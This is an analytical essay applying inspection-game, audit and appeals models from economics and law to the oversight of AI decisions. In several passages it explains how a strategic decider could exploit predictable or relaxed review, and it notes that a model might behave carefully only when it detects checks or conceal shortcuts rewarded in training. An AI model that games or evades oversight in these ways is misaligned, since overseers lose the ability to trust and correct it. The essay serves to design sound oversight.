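The paradox depends on several assumptions, the first of which is that the decider has only two possible actions. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, allows several levels of effort and finds that penalties can then affect which kinds of violation occur. Suppose a full check costs the decider 10, a skim costs 4 and skipping the case costs nothing. An audit costs the reviewer 2, and the reviewer gains 20 for catching a skim and 40 for catching a skipped case. If the penalties are 30 for skimming and 40 for skipping, the decider alternates between full checks and skipping, and skips 5% of cases. If the penalty for skipping rises to 60, the decider alternates between full checks and skimming instead, and skims 10% of cases. The violations are less serious but twice as common, because the reviewer gains half as much from catching each one.

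Franckx also describes a simpler failure. If an audit costs more than any catch is worth to the reviewer, the reviewer never audits, and deciders do as little as possible whatever the penalty. This could easily happen with AI decisions, where an expert's hour may cost far more than a single error.

In laboratory experiments, people follow the theory only partly. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play a version of the game for money. Half of them could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. A theft gained 5 points, and getting caught cost 6 points in one condition and 25 in the other. In equilibrium, the higher penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Instead, it reduced thefts too, because inspections fell less than the theory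 implied and stealing became less profitable on average.

Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully rational. But each participant played only 15 rounds at each penalty, and Rauhut found in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009) that people learn slowly in this game. Reviewers with years of experience might cut their inspections further, and AI systems trained on millions of rounds might come closer to the equilibrium than people do.

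Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, drop the assumption of perfect rationality. In their simulations, citizens and inspectors copy peers who are doing better. High penalties then do suppress crime, as do penalties that barely exceed the gain from crime, while intermediate ones work worst. But when inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the size of the penalty stops mattering. The outcome then depends on whether the initial crime rate is above or below the ratio of inspection cost to reward (m/b in the example), and if it is below, everyone ends up a criminal.

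The likely reason is that a small group of inspectors changes its habits quickly. They find little crime at first, so they all stop inspecting, and when crime rises there is no active inspector left to copy. Real organisations can restart inspections, so the result is too pessimistic as a forecast. But it shows how a good early record can lead a small review team to stop reviewing, which is a plausible danger when AI decisions vastly outnumber overseers.

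### Binding the reviewer to a rule

According to Franckx, the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen answered Tsebelis by arguing that the police can announce a policy and stick to it even when doing so no longer benefits them. Game theorists call a player who moves first in this way a *Stackelberg leader*. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), shows that this kind of leadership applies naturally to inspectors.

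Suppose that the reviewer must audit 11% of decisions whatever the audits turn up. With a penalty of 90, shortcuts lose money, so the decider stops taking them. Every audit from then on costs 2 and finds nothing. A reviewer who was free to stop would do so, and the shortcuts would return, but the rule forbids it. A higher penalty is now useful because it lets the reviewer write a cheaper rule:

| Penalty | Audits, reviewer free to choose | Errors, reviewer free to choose | Audits under a binding rule | Errors under a binding rule |
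|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 5% | Just over 10% | None |
| 190 | 5% | 5% | Just over 5% | None |

The rule has to stay in force through a long run of clean audits. A law or contract could fix the audit rate, a separate budget could protect it, or a computer could draw the cases and log whether someone reviewed them. The minimum rate of random review that overseers need to measure silent errors can also serve as this rule, but only if it is above the deterrence threshold. A minimum of 0.03% would usually be far too low.

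A strategic decider can exploit rules that relax review after a good record. Under Dodge's factory plan, inspectors check only 5% of items after seeing 100 good ones in a row. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, a decider could behave for 100 decisions and then take shortcuts until an audit caught one, which would take 20 decisions on average. It would gain 190 from the 19 undetected shortcuts and lose 90 on the last, a net gain of 100 per cycle. To prevent this, the overseers would have to keep even the lightest level of review above the threshold that deters shortcuts, or raise the penalty.

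Commitment also fails if the reviews run out. An abstract published by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, describes a game in which an inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over time, and commitment can induce legal behaviour only while some remain. Overseers with 300 reviews a day should therefore avoid using them all early in the day, or at least keep deciders from learning that none are left. *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) compares committing to an announced strategy with waiting to see how much non-compliance there is, and finds that the better choice depends on how strongly each side responds to the other.

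### Auditing some reports more than others

Auditing every report at the same rate wastes effort, because some reports are not worth faking. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) work out how to set a separate audit probability for each type of report. They have in mind programmes where the agency can check only some claims, such as US Supplemental Security Income, which pays only people who declare less than $2,000 in countable assets.

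In one of their examples, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An audit that exposes a false claim to the higher payment costs the applicant 4. Nobody gains by claiming too little, so the agency audits only the higher claims. Someone entitled to 1 gets 1 by telling the truth and an average of 2 − 4p by lying, where p is the audit probability, so they do better by telling the truth once p exceeds 25%.

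At exactly 25%, people are equally well off lying or being honest, and the model does not predict which they will choose. Das and colleagues judge every policy by the equilibrium that is worst for the agency, here the one in which everyone entitled to 1 lies. The agency's net benefit per applicant is then 0.25, compared with almost 1.9 if it audits slightly more and everyone tells the truth. This is a good reason to audit somewhat above the threshold, particularly as overseers rarely know a decider's exact gain.

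The same structure holds with many types of report. Everyone below some level of entitlement exaggerates, choosing whichever false report pays best given the risk of an audit, and everyone above that level tells the truth. The best policy generally audits higher claims more often, and it may tolerate some lying if audits are expensive. If nearly everyone is entitled to the top payment, paying it to all applicants can cost less than checking them. For an AI coding agent, a high claim might be a report that the work is finished and fully tested, which deserves more audits than a report that the agent failed.

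Das and colleagues also consider a fixed budget of audits, under which applicants can protect one another by lying together. In the example, if 1,000 applicants are all honest, 500 claim the higher payment, and auditing a quarter of those claims takes 125 audits. But if the agency can do only 125 audits and everyone claims the higher payment, each claim has a 12.5% chance of an audit, and lying becomes profitable. To prevent this, the agency needs capacity for more than 250 audits, twice what it would use if everyone were honest, and a policy of using all of it on the higher claims whenever there are suspiciously many.

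When audits have a cost per case and no fixed limit, Das and colleagues prove that an agency gains nothing by looking at the week's reports before setting its audit probabilities, provided two conditions hold. The penalty must not rise proportionally faster than the payment, and each applicant must be too small to affect the overall pattern of reports. Applicants then respond only to the probabilities they end up facing, which the agency could have announced in advance.

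A large AI deployment may violate the second condition. Unlike a million benefit claims from a million people, a million AI decisions may all come from one model, and an update can change all of its reports overnight. The proof does not cover that case, and the budget example suggests that spare capacity would be valuable in it.

The paper confirms that commitment removes the paradox of penalties. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve its audit probabilities, which leaves every applicant's incentives the same and costs less. Higher penalties therefore never make the agency worse off. For this result, Das and colleagues assume that audits are always right, and they leave mistaken audits to future work. If audits could be mistaken, a higher penalty would also fall on honest people.

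### Rewards for passing an inspection

Buyers of AI services can seldom impose large fines, but they can withhold payment. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) studies a client who pays an AI company to write code and cannot see whether the company is using its best model or a cheaper one. The client can learn a little for free by checking whether the code compiles, and more by paying an expert to inspect it.

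If the client can commit to inspecting at random, no contract is best, because the client can always save money by halving the inspection rate and doubling the payment for passing, which leaves the company's incentives unchanged. Repeating this leads towards a contract under which the client almost never inspects but pays a very large sum when the company passes an inspection. This resembles Becker's tiny chance of an enormous penalty, with a reward in place of the penalty. It is equally unrealistic, because the client could not afford the reward and a cautious company would not accept the gamble.

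Garbuz and colleagues offer two restrictions that restore a best contract. One forbids the client to pay more after an inspection than without one. The other drops commitment, so the client inspects at random only if inspecting and not inspecting cost the same.

In their numerical example, the effort the client wants costs the company 1, and both the free signal and the inspection are only loosely related to effort. The best contract without randomness costs the client 6.6 on average, including inspections. Random inspection lowers this to 6.375 under the first restriction, with an inspection probability of 62.5%, and to 6.315 under the second, with a probability of 52.5%. These savings are only 3% to 4%, and the inspection rates are far above the 10% in the claims-officer example. When a review reveals little about how carefully someone worked, occasional checks may be too weak an incentive.

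### Deterrence during training

A claims officer who reads an announcement about audits can change their behaviour the same day. For an AI system, deterrence can mean three things: training the model under random penalties, the deployed model's reaction to information about checks, and pressure on the company responsible for the system.

Suppose developers want training to subtract 1 point for every wrong output but can review only 1% of outputs. They can subtract 100 points for each wrong output they review and nothing for the others. The average penalty for a wrong output is still 1 point, because 1% × 100 = 1. In general, if developers review a random fraction of outputs and divide the penalty by that fraction, the expected training signal is the same as if they reviewed everything.

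The drawback is a noisier penalty, which is now either 0 or 100 points for any one wrong output, with a standard deviation of about 10. Over 10,000 wrong outputs, the average penalty would typically be within 0.1 or so of the intended 1 point, which may be accurate enough. It would not be accurate enough for a rare flaw, because the first penalty might take months to arrive and this kind of training responds only to penalties that occur. A human decider, by contrast, may respond to a threat that nobody carries out.

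Becker's threshold also applies to training. Suppose an automatic score gives an output 10 extra points for a shortcut that looks good, while a reviewer who spots it cancels those points and subtracts 90. If reviewers examine fewer than 10% of outputs, the average signal favours the shortcut, and training will tend to reinforce it. A larger penalty solves this in theory, but developers often cap extreme rewards to keep training stable, which would bring the average penalty back down.

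The selection also has to be unpredictable. If reviewers always examined long outputs, training could produce a model that is careful only in long ones.

In the mid-2010s, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using human checks on randomly chosen decisions. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* illustrates the idea with a system that buys assets. A simple rule, such as buying anything whose price should rise by tomorrow, might go wrong because the asset could be frozen or the purchase could cause ethical or legal trouble. Listing every such exception in advance is hard, and having a person approve each purchase would be slow. Under Christiano's proposal, the system predicts what a human would decide if consulted and acts on that prediction. In a small random share of cases, a human makes the decision instead, and the system learns from it.

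The system cannot tell which cases will go to a human, so it does best by predicting the human's decision accurately in every case. Because people decide so few cases, they can spend longer on each and make fewer mistakes. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* argues that the scheme is close to ordinary supervised learning, in which developers collect and label examples, train a system and then deploy it. The main differences are that the labelled examples are a random subset of the cases the system faces in use, and that training never stops. A later forum post makes the same point in its title, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*.

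In Christiano's scheme, unlike an audit, the human supplies the right decision, so nobody has to work out how large a penalty would outweigh the gain from a shortcut. But good predictions on the sampled cases are only evidence of good predictions elsewhere on average, and a single disastrous purchase would probably fall outside the sample. The system also learns to match the human's judgement, including any mistakes that longer thought does not remove.

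### Deterring a deployed model or its operator

A model's weights are fixed once training ends, so later reviews do not change it unless someone feeds the results back. It may still react to being told about checks. If an operator states in its instructions that reviewers will audit 10% of its outputs, the model might take more care, perhaps because its training included similar situations. Becker's calculation does not guarantee this, since the model may have nothing to lose. The reaction could also be harmful, because a model that is careful when it sees signs of a check may be careless when it sees none. Overseers who want a representative sample should therefore draw it after the model has acted, and give no sign beforehand of which decisions they will audit.

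The companies that build and run AI systems fit the economic models much better. They can read an announced policy, estimate the cost of a penalty and fix a model before anyone reviews it. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Neoh and colleagues, 2026) proposes using *security games* to oversee the people and institutions behind AI. In these games, a defender with limited resources commits to a pattern of inspections or patrols, and an attacker responds to it.

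*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the deterrence threshold to firms, so that a firm complies if compliance costs less than the total penalty multiplied by the probability of detection. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots 80% of the deficiencies in those, so each audit has a 32% chance of detecting a given deficiency. If fixing the deficiency costs $100,000, the total penalty has to exceed about $312,000 for a single audit to deter the firm. Over three annual audits, the chance of detection rises to 69%, but if the firm avoids a compliance cost every year, it also saves more by waiting.

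The book recommends improving the detection rate or choosing controls by risk rather than hiring more auditors. Inspecting 10 controls at the old detection rate and spotting every deficiency in 8 of them both raise the chance of catching a deficiency to 40%. The case for better detection therefore rests on cost, and automated checks can be very cheap. India's data protection rules already supply the commitment that the inspection game lacks, by requiring an independent audit of the most significant data-handling firms every year, even if the previous audit found nothing.

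## Models of appeal: who chooses the decisions to be reviewed

In the audit models, overseers choose which decisions to examine, whereas in an appeal, someone who already knows the case makes that choice. When an insurer's AI system denies a claim, for example, the claimant often knows long before a reviewer opens the file that the system got the facts wrong.

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) treats litigants' knowledge of whether they were wrongly treated as the main economic reason for having appeals. A legal system could instead spend more on trials, but that would raise the cost of every case. If mostly wrongly treated litigants appeal, the higher court needs to hear only the cases where its review is likely to be useful.

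The argument works only if an appeal is worth more to people with a good case. Suppose winning an appeal is worth $1,000 to a claimant, and reviewers overturn 80% of wrong denials and 20% of right ones. An appeal is then worth $800 on average to a claimant who was wrongly denied and $200 to one who was rightly denied. If preparing an appeal costs $500, only claimants who were wrongly denied will appeal.

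Suppose also that 500 of the insurer's 10,000 denials are wrong. The reviewers receive 500 appeals and correct 400 errors. If they instead drew 500 denials at random, they would see about 25 wrong ones and correct 20, but they would also reverse about 95 correct denials. With the same number of reviews, letting denied claimants choose which decisions are reviewed corrects twenty times as many errors and causes no wrongful reversals.

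If the cost of an appeal doesn't fall between $200 and $800, the insurer can move it there with a fee or a subsidy. If an appeal costs only $50 to prepare, everybody appeals, but a $450 fee raises the cost to $500, so only claimants who deserve to win appeal. If an appeal costs $900, nobody appeals, but a $400 subsidy lowers the cost to $500, with the same result. To set the fee or subsidy, the insurer needs only a rough idea of what an appeal is worth to each group, and doesn't need to know which claimants deserve to win.

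A single fee works badly when the stakes vary. A claimant wrongly denied $100 expects only $80 from an appeal and won't pay $500 to file one, while a claimant rightly denied $5,000 expects $1,000 and will pay it. The fee would have to rise with the size of the claim. A deposit that the insurer refunds after a successful appeal costs people with good cases less on average than a fee of the same size. With a $200 deposit and $50 in preparation costs, a claimant wrongly denied $1,000 loses the deposit one time in five and still expects to gain $710. A claimant rightly denied the same amount loses the deposit four times in five and expects to lose $10. But people who don't have $200 to spare won't appeal, however good their case is.

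### Whether reviewers can ignore the appeal itself

*A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (Schwartz, 1995) objected that rational judges would destroy the separation between claimants with wrong denials and those with right ones. If only people with wrong denials appeal, a reviewer who understands the system can infer from the appeal that the denial was wrong, and can reverse it without reading the file. An appeal would then be worth the full $1,000 to everybody, so claimants with right denials would appeal too, and the reviewer could no longer infer anything from an appeal. Schwartz doubted that the game has any equilibrium.

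Shavell had seen the problem and suggested that rules of procedure should forbid judges to make the inference. Schwartz replied that this is "not subgame perfect", game theorists' term for a plan that somebody would want to abandon when the time came to carry it out. In his *Reply to a Comment* (1996), Shavell reported that he had asked several teachers of civil procedure, who agreed that it would be unseemly, and perhaps reversible error, for an appeals judge to cite the appeal as a reason for the ruling.

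That is a reasonable answer for courts, where judges have to justify their rulings from the trial record, although it can't stop a judge from making the inference privately. With AI reviewers, a designer can do better by mixing appealed decisions with randomly drawn ones and not labelling them. Every file would need arguments on both sides, because otherwise the appellant's arguments would show which cases had been appealed.

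Schwartz also pointed out that litigants in Shavell's model choose whether to appeal but not whether to go to court. In practice, a more accurate first stage might discourage weak claims, and a model that leaves out this benefit will make appeals look better by comparison.

### Decisions that nobody bothers to appeal

Shavell's second model, in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), is about preventing errors, whereas his first is about correcting them after they happen. In the second model, a decider sets the sum that one party must pay another. The right sum is 100, an appeal costs each side 10, and the appeals court always replaces a wrong sum with 100.

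If the decider awards 115, the payer will spend 10 on an appeal to save 15. If the decider awards 108, an appeal costs more than it saves. Awards between 90 and 110 therefore go unappealed. A decider who would like to award 150, perhaps because of a bribe or an unusual view of justice, awards 110, the most the payer will accept without appealing. A decider who prefers 95 awards 95, and the appeals court has no influence on the award.

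No appeals take place in this model, yet the threat of one moves the award from 150 to 110. A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence that an appeals process is useless. It is equally poor evidence that the decisions are right, since every award in the model could be off by 10. The size of any penalty for reversal doesn't matter, because a decider who wants a high award already prefers an uncontested 110 to a corrected 100. Letting the parties settle instead of appealing doesn't help the decider, since the parties would settle on a sum between 90 and 110, and the decider could do at least as well by awarding their own preferred sum in that range.

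The result depends on both sides being able to appeal. If only the recipient can, nobody contests a high award, and the decider who prefers to award 150 does so. Shavell gives the example of US Social Security benefits, where the applicant is effectively the only litigant. With many AI decisions, too, only the recipient can appeal, so if appeals change how an insurer's system decides claims, they will make it more generous.

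An appeals court could get a decider who prefers 150 to award exactly 100 if it could commit to replacing contested awards with 90, a wrong answer. Awards between 80 and 100 would then go unappealed, and the decider would choose 100. Courts can't openly do this because they have to follow the law. A company could write such a rule into its software, but it would punish some people for an error in their favour.

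### Complaints or patrols

Overseers could instead check decisions at random, as in the audit models. Shavell's Proposition 3 shows that either random review or appeals can be better. Random review deters only if it keeps happening, so it always costs something. But if the expected penalty is high enough, random review gets the decider to choose exactly 100, which appeals do not.

For example, suppose the harm from a wrong award is the square of its distance from 100, divided by 100. An award of 110 then causes a harm of 1, and an award of 150 causes a harm of 25. Suppose also that awarding 150 is worth 10 to the decider and the penalty is 90, so the deterrence threshold is a 10% review rate. Each random review costs 20.

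| Arrangement | Award | Harm per case | Review cost per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either side can appeal | 110 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the recipient can appeal | 150 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Random review of 11% | 100 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Random review of 5% | 150, corrected to 100 if reviewed | 23.75 | 1 | 24.75 |

Two-sided appeals do best here, but random review at 11% would do better if a review cost less than about 9. Random review at that rate is far better than one-sided appeals. Overseers in the million-decision example can review only 0.03% of decisions, far below the threshold, so they have to rely on complaints if anybody is in a position to make them.

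Shavell notes that McCubbins and Schwartz had made a similar point informally in 1984 about the US Congress, which can oversee government agencies with fewer resources by listening to complaints than by investigating. Political scientists call listening to complaints "fire alarm" oversight and investigating "police patrol" oversight. Complaints take fewer resources because the people who make them have already seen the decision, whereas investigators have to examine each decision themselves.

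### Uncertain appeals, subsidies and the right to refuse

Real deciders can't predict exactly who will appeal. When Shavell lets the cost of an appeal vary between litigants in a way the decider cannot observe, some appeals do occur, and they cost money. The decider no longer has a completely safe range, so even one who prefers 95 moves a little closer to 100. A higher penalty for reversal now also brings awards closer to the right sum.

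Uncertainty also changes the case for subsidies. In the basic model, a full subsidy is ideal because it shrinks the unappealed range to exactly 100 and costs nothing, since nobody ever claims it. With uncertainty, appeals do happen, and a subsidy also pays for cases that cost more to hear than they are worth.

An appeals court could save that money by refusing such cases, but this weakens the threat of appeal. In one of Shavell's examples, with the numbers multiplied by ten, the right award is 100 and the decider prefers 20. An appeal costs each side 10 in a tenth of cases, 20 in half of them and 30 in the rest. If the court must hear every appeal, the decider awards 80, and only the tenth with the cheapest appeals contest it. Correcting an award of 80 is worth about 13 to society but costs the two sides 20 in total, so a court with discretion would refuse. Knowing this, the decider lowers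 the award to about 65, just above the level at which the court would start to hear appeals from the middle group. The average loss per case, including the cost of appeals, rises from 14 to about 38. In a second example, where errors do very little harm, discretion makes things better.

This is another form of the commitment problem from the inspection game. Each refusal is sensible by itself, but deciders learn which cases the court will refuse. A review team that refuses small complaints about an AI system should expect small errors to accumulate if anything in the system's training rewards them.

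Inconsistency among reviewers need not change which awards are appealed. If half the reviewers would award 80 and the other half 120, and nobody can predict who will get the case, the parties expect 100 on average, so awards between 90 and 110 again go unappealed, just as if every reviewer were right. This no longer holds if the parties can find out which reviewer they will face. Shavell also shows that when the right answer varies from case to case and the parties know only its average, appeals can move a good decision towards that average and make it worse.

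### Which rulings look suspicious

A court that can refuse cases has to guess which rulings are worth reviewing. *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy* (Cameron, Segal and Songer, 2000) models how the US Supreme Court makes this choice in cases about police searches. Each court has its own limit on how intrusive a search can be before the evidence must be thrown out. In the main version of the model, the lower court is more liberal, so its limit is lower. Everyone can see some of the facts, such as whether the police searched a home or had a warrant, but only the lower court, which has gone through the testimony, knows the rest.

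If a liberal lower court admits the evidence, a conservative Supreme Court has no reason to review the decision, because it would accept any search that the liberal court accepts. If the liberal court excludes the evidence, the Supreme Court might have allowed the search. Even then, a review isn't worth the effort if the visible facts already make the search look very intrusive.

In the paper's worked example, the courts' limits are 0 and 1 on a scale of intrusiveness, the hidden facts shift a typical case by about one unit, and a review counts as half as bad as a wrong outcome. The Supreme Court never reviews decisions to admit evidence, or decisions to exclude it when the visible intrusiveness is above about 0.69. It reviews two-thirds of the other exclusions, the rate at which the lower court gains nothing on average by following its own view.

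Cameron and colleagues tested the model on 273 appeals to the Supreme Court between 1972 and 1986. The Court was conservative on searches in those years, and most of the lower courts were more liberal. When a lower court had admitted the evidence, the estimated chance of review was close to zero, rising to about 15% for the most intrusive searches. The chance was about 50% when a liberal lower court had excluded the evidence. When a more conservative lower court had excluded it, the chance was also about 50% for less intrusive searches, but 18% for more intrusive ones.

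The contrast between admitted and excluded evidence is large, but the drop from 50% to 18% rests on few cases and is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The contrast may also reflect who asks for review. When a court excludes evidence, the government is usually the one asking, and the paper notes that the involvement of the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer before the Court, greatly raises the chance of review.

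*Judicial Auditing* (Spitzer and Talley, 2000) distinguishes review for imprecision from review for ideological bias. A reviewer who thinks a decider is merely imprecise tends to check rulings in both directions, while one who suspects bias concentrates on rulings that go the way the decider leans. An insurer whose AI system makes scattered mistakes should therefore review approvals and denials alike. If the insurer suspects that training on past costs has made the system too strict, it should review mainly denials, particularly of claims that look strong on the visible facts.

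Reviewers can also use a decision-maker's record to choose what to review. According to Lindquist, Haire and Songer, in *Supreme Court Auditing of the US Courts of Appeals*, the Supreme Court decides where to direct its attention partly by how often a circuit's judges dissent, how often their decisions are reversed, and how far the circuit's goals conflict with its own. In 2020 the legal scholar Ryan Copus proposed a statistical version, in which software learns how a court's judges usually rule and flags the rulings that don't fit. That could work well for judges who make different mistakes, but it would miss an error that every copy of an AI model makes, because the error would be the usual ruling.

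A reviewer may also choose a case in order to learn from it. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) cites research on learning in judicial hierarchies, including a 2017 model by Beim. The most useful ruling to review for learning, as for settling rules, may be a correct one. Cameron and colleagues mention that justices look for "well-percolated" questions, which several lower courts have already worked through, and that new rules often come from cases on which the circuits disagree. An overseer of AI systems could look for similar disagreements between models, or between runs of one model.

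### Reports from outsiders and from the decider

People who aren't parties to a decision can also start a review by reporting what they saw. Shavell suggests that such reports could discipline an agent much as appeals do if somebody is naturally placed to see what the agent did, can report it credibly, and has a motive to do so. His example is an employee whose manager keeps arriving late, which leaves the employee with extra work. Even in this example the conditions can easily fail, because the lateness may be hard to prove and the manager may find a way to punish the employee for reporting it.

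An engineer who notices that a company's AI system is skipping safety tests meets the first condition but often has too little motive to report it, which is the third. Overseers can strengthen the motive by offering protection or a reward, but rewarding every report would bring in weak reports along with good ones, as free appeals do.

The decider often knows the most about its own mistakes. Suppose that the claims officer from the audit models discovers an old mistake, and that auditors review 11% of files and impose a penalty of 90 for a mistake they find. The expected penalty for keeping quiet is about 10, so the officer does better to report the mistake if the penalty for a reported mistake is lower than that. If auditors reviewed only 0.03% of files, the expected penalty would be about 0.03, and almost any embarrassment about reporting would outweigh it. Voluntary reports therefore depend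 on a reasonable amount of random review. The penalty for reporting a deliberate shortcut also has to exceed the gain from it, or the decider could benefit by cheating and then confessing.

### When the prospect of appeal makes first decisions worse

In the models so far, appeals either improve the first decision or leave it unchanged. Hübert shows that appeals can do harm even if every judge wants the right outcome. In this model, a trial judge chooses how much effort to put into a case. More effort is more likely to uncover useful but imperfect evidence. The judge then rules, and the loser decides how much effort to put into finding a mistake that would persuade the appeals court.

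A richer litigant can mount a stronger appeal, so a judge who dislikes being reversed has a reason to rule for the richer side. Suppose she thinks a poor plaintiff has a 55% chance of being in the right against a rich company. The company would expose a wrong ruling against it 80% of the time, and the plaintiff only 20% of the time. Her chance of reversal is then 36% if she rules for the plaintiff and 11% if she rules for the company, so she may rule for the company even though she thinks it is probably in the wrong.

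A ruling for the plaintiff leaves an error uncorrected 9% of the time, compared with 44% for a ruling for the company. With these numbers, she favours the company only if a reversal bothers her at least 1.4 times as much as an uncorrected error. If reversals didn't bother her at all, she might instead rule for the plaintiff in a doubtful case, because she could rely on the company to get an error corrected.

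Appeals can also make a judge careless. If reviewers will correct 80% of her errors, avoiding an error does only a fifth as much good as it would without review, so a judge who cares only about the final outcome has less reason to study the file. A strong dislike of being reversed gives her more reason to be careful. Some of this carelessness may be efficient, because an organisation that can correct errors cheaply has less reason to pay for a very accurate first stage. But carelessness does harm wherever errors go unappealed.

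Hübert contrasts these results with earlier "team models" by Cameron and Kornhauser, in which appeals within a hierarchy of unbiased judges minimize errors. One model assumes that litigants are equally well informed, and the other that judges don't mind being reversed. Hübert drops both assumptions. The danger is therefore greatest where the parties have unequal resources and the decider minds being reversed, which fairly describes a patient's dispute with a large insurer.

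Some deciders may even want their decisions appealed. Shavell cites a 2005 model by Levy in which judges provoke appeals to show their talent. This incentive requires an audience that evaluates judges by what happens on appeal. A company could create the same incentive by accident if it scored an AI system on how many of its decisions were upheld on review and gave no credit for decisions that nobody contested.

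Carelessness in a trained model is fairly simple to remedy in principle. Developers should score the model's original decision against the reviewers' correction. If they score the corrected decision instead, they reward the model for errors that somebody else fixed. To prevent the bias towards stronger litigants, they would also have to check some decisions that nobody appealed, because otherwise most corrections would come from appeals by the better-resourced side.

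### Triggers for AI decisions

An organisation that runs an AI system can use several of these triggers at once, and each has its own blind spots.

| What triggers the review | What it draws on | Errors it tends to leave silent |
|---|---|---|
| An appeal by an affected person | Private knowledge of the case | Errors in the person's favour, and errors that the person never learns about or can't afford to contest |
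| A challenge by an opposing AI system | A second reading of the file | Errors that both systems make, and facts missing from the file |
| An automatic score | Patterns in past errors | New kinds of error, and wrong decisions that look ordinary |
| The model's own report | The model's confidence and its record of what it did | Confident mistakes, and shortcuts that training has rewarded it for concealing |
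| A report by an employee or outsider | Direct observation of how the system works | Harms too small or too widely spread for anybody to pursue |

An opposing AI system is most useful when no person loses from a decision. An insurer could have one challenge overpayments, so that appeals would cover errors in both directions. The system would need an incentive to choose its challenges well. If it earned 4 points for a successful challenge and lost 1 for a failed one, it would do best to challenge whenever the chance of success was above 20%. A larger penalty for failure would make it more selective, much as a deposit does for human appellants. Experiments on debate test whether arguments between AI systems help a human reviewer reach the right answer.

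Shavell raises the possibility that an agent and the person who should report the agent might collude. Two copies of a model might have the same effect without colluding, since they would tend to accept the same mistakes. An opposing system from a different developer, with access to different records, is a better substitute for a losing party than a second copy.

An automatic score is like the visible facts in the Supreme Court model. It helps reviewers decide where to look, but a decider with information the score leaves out can exploit what it misses. In Cameron and colleagues' model, the lower court follows its own view in exactly the cases that look too safe to review. None of the triggers can therefore replace the random floor.

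### When appeals cost almost nothing to write

AI can now draft a competent appeal in minutes. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) explains why cheap appeals can be a problem even when each appellant behaves sensibly. In its example, an appeal costs the appellant $40,000, the opponent $30,000 and the court $30,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. Society gains from an appeal only if the chance of success is above 40%. But the appellant pays only $40,000 of the $100,000 total, and so will appeal if the chance is above 16%.

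If AI cut the appellant's cost to $1,000 and left the other costs unchanged, the appellant would appeal whenever the chance of success was above 0.4%, while society would gain only if it was above about 24%. The number of appeals worth hearing would rise, but by far less than the number worth filing. In theory, charging the appellant the $60,000 that the appeal costs everybody else would make the two thresholds equal. Shavell sees substantial practical obstacles to such fees, partly because the authorities lack the information to set them.

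Shavell also proposes a cheaper first step in which the court takes a brief look before deciding whether to hear the appeal. In the original example, the brief look costs $20,000 in total and shows that the chance of success is either 10% or 90%. The best policy is then to drop cases with an initial chance below 23%, take a brief look at those between 23% and 69%, and give those above 69% a full appeal at once. Shavell would let appellants choose between the two routes, because those unsure of winning would choose the brief look to avoid the expense of a full appeal. That incentive largely disappears when AI writes both kinds of appeal for almost nothing. Reviewers would then have to screen every appeal themselves or charge more for the full version.

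Shavell's two earlier models seem to conflict on free appeals. In the 2006 model, free appeals are ideal because they keep the decider from departing from the right answer, but in the 1995 model they lead everyone who lost to appeal. The results differ mainly because the reviewer in the basic 2006 model never makes a mistake, so nobody gains by contesting a correct decision.

The insurance example shows how much the reviewer's accuracy matters. If appeals are free, all 10,000 claimants appeal. Reviewers who overturn 80% of wrong denials and 20% of right ones will correct 400 errors and make 1,900 wrongful reversals. If they overturned only 1% of right denials, they would make 95 wrongful reversals. A hopeless appeal would then be worth only $10 to the claimant, so a fee slightly above that would discourage it, and few people with a good case would be unable to pay.

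## Models of review depth: quick checks against full re-examination

When a court takes a brief look before deciding whether to hear an appeal, it is choosing how deeply to review the case. Courts use several standard depths of review, each with a rough equivalent for AI decisions.

### Fresh decisions and clear errors

In *de novo* review of an AI decision, a person would work through the file and reach their own answer, preferably before seeing the system's. Under the *clear-error* standard, reviewers who disagree with a judge's finding of fact reverse it only if they have, in the Supreme Court's 1948 wording, a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake.

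Suppose an AI system gets 98% of yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer working independently gets 90% right. They disagree in 11.6% of cases, with the system right in 9.8% and the reviewer in 1.8%, so the reviewer has about a 16% chance of being right when they disagree. Letting this reviewer decide every case afresh would therefore make the results much worse. The reviewer should reverse a decision only when the file alone would justify more than 98% confidence in the other answer, which is close to a clear-error standard.

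Appeal courts also defer to trial judges on facts because the judges heard the witnesses. An AI system has less of an advantage over its reviewer, who can usually read whatever it read, though perhaps not in the time available. Appeal courts decide questions of law afresh because the answers will govern later cases. For an insurer's AI system, the equivalent question would be whether its instructions define "emergency" correctly, and a reviewer should decide that afresh even if the system is excellent at reading medical files.

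### Checking only the reasons

France's Court of Cassation can annul a decision for inadequate reasoning without suggesting that the outcome was wrong. It can then send the case back, normally to a different court. Unlike an ordinary French appeals court, it cannot reopen the facts and substitute its own decision.

*What cassation taught me about evaluating AI*, a blog post by a developer of AI tools, says that most tests of language models resemble an ordinary appeal because they check only whether the answer is correct. Its example is a trial in which one dose of a treatment cut infections by 77% among at-risk patients. A model summarises this as "the treatment cuts the risk of infection". The summary may be true, but one trial in one group of patients does not establish it for everyone, so a cassation-style reviewer would send it back even though a test of correctness might pass it.

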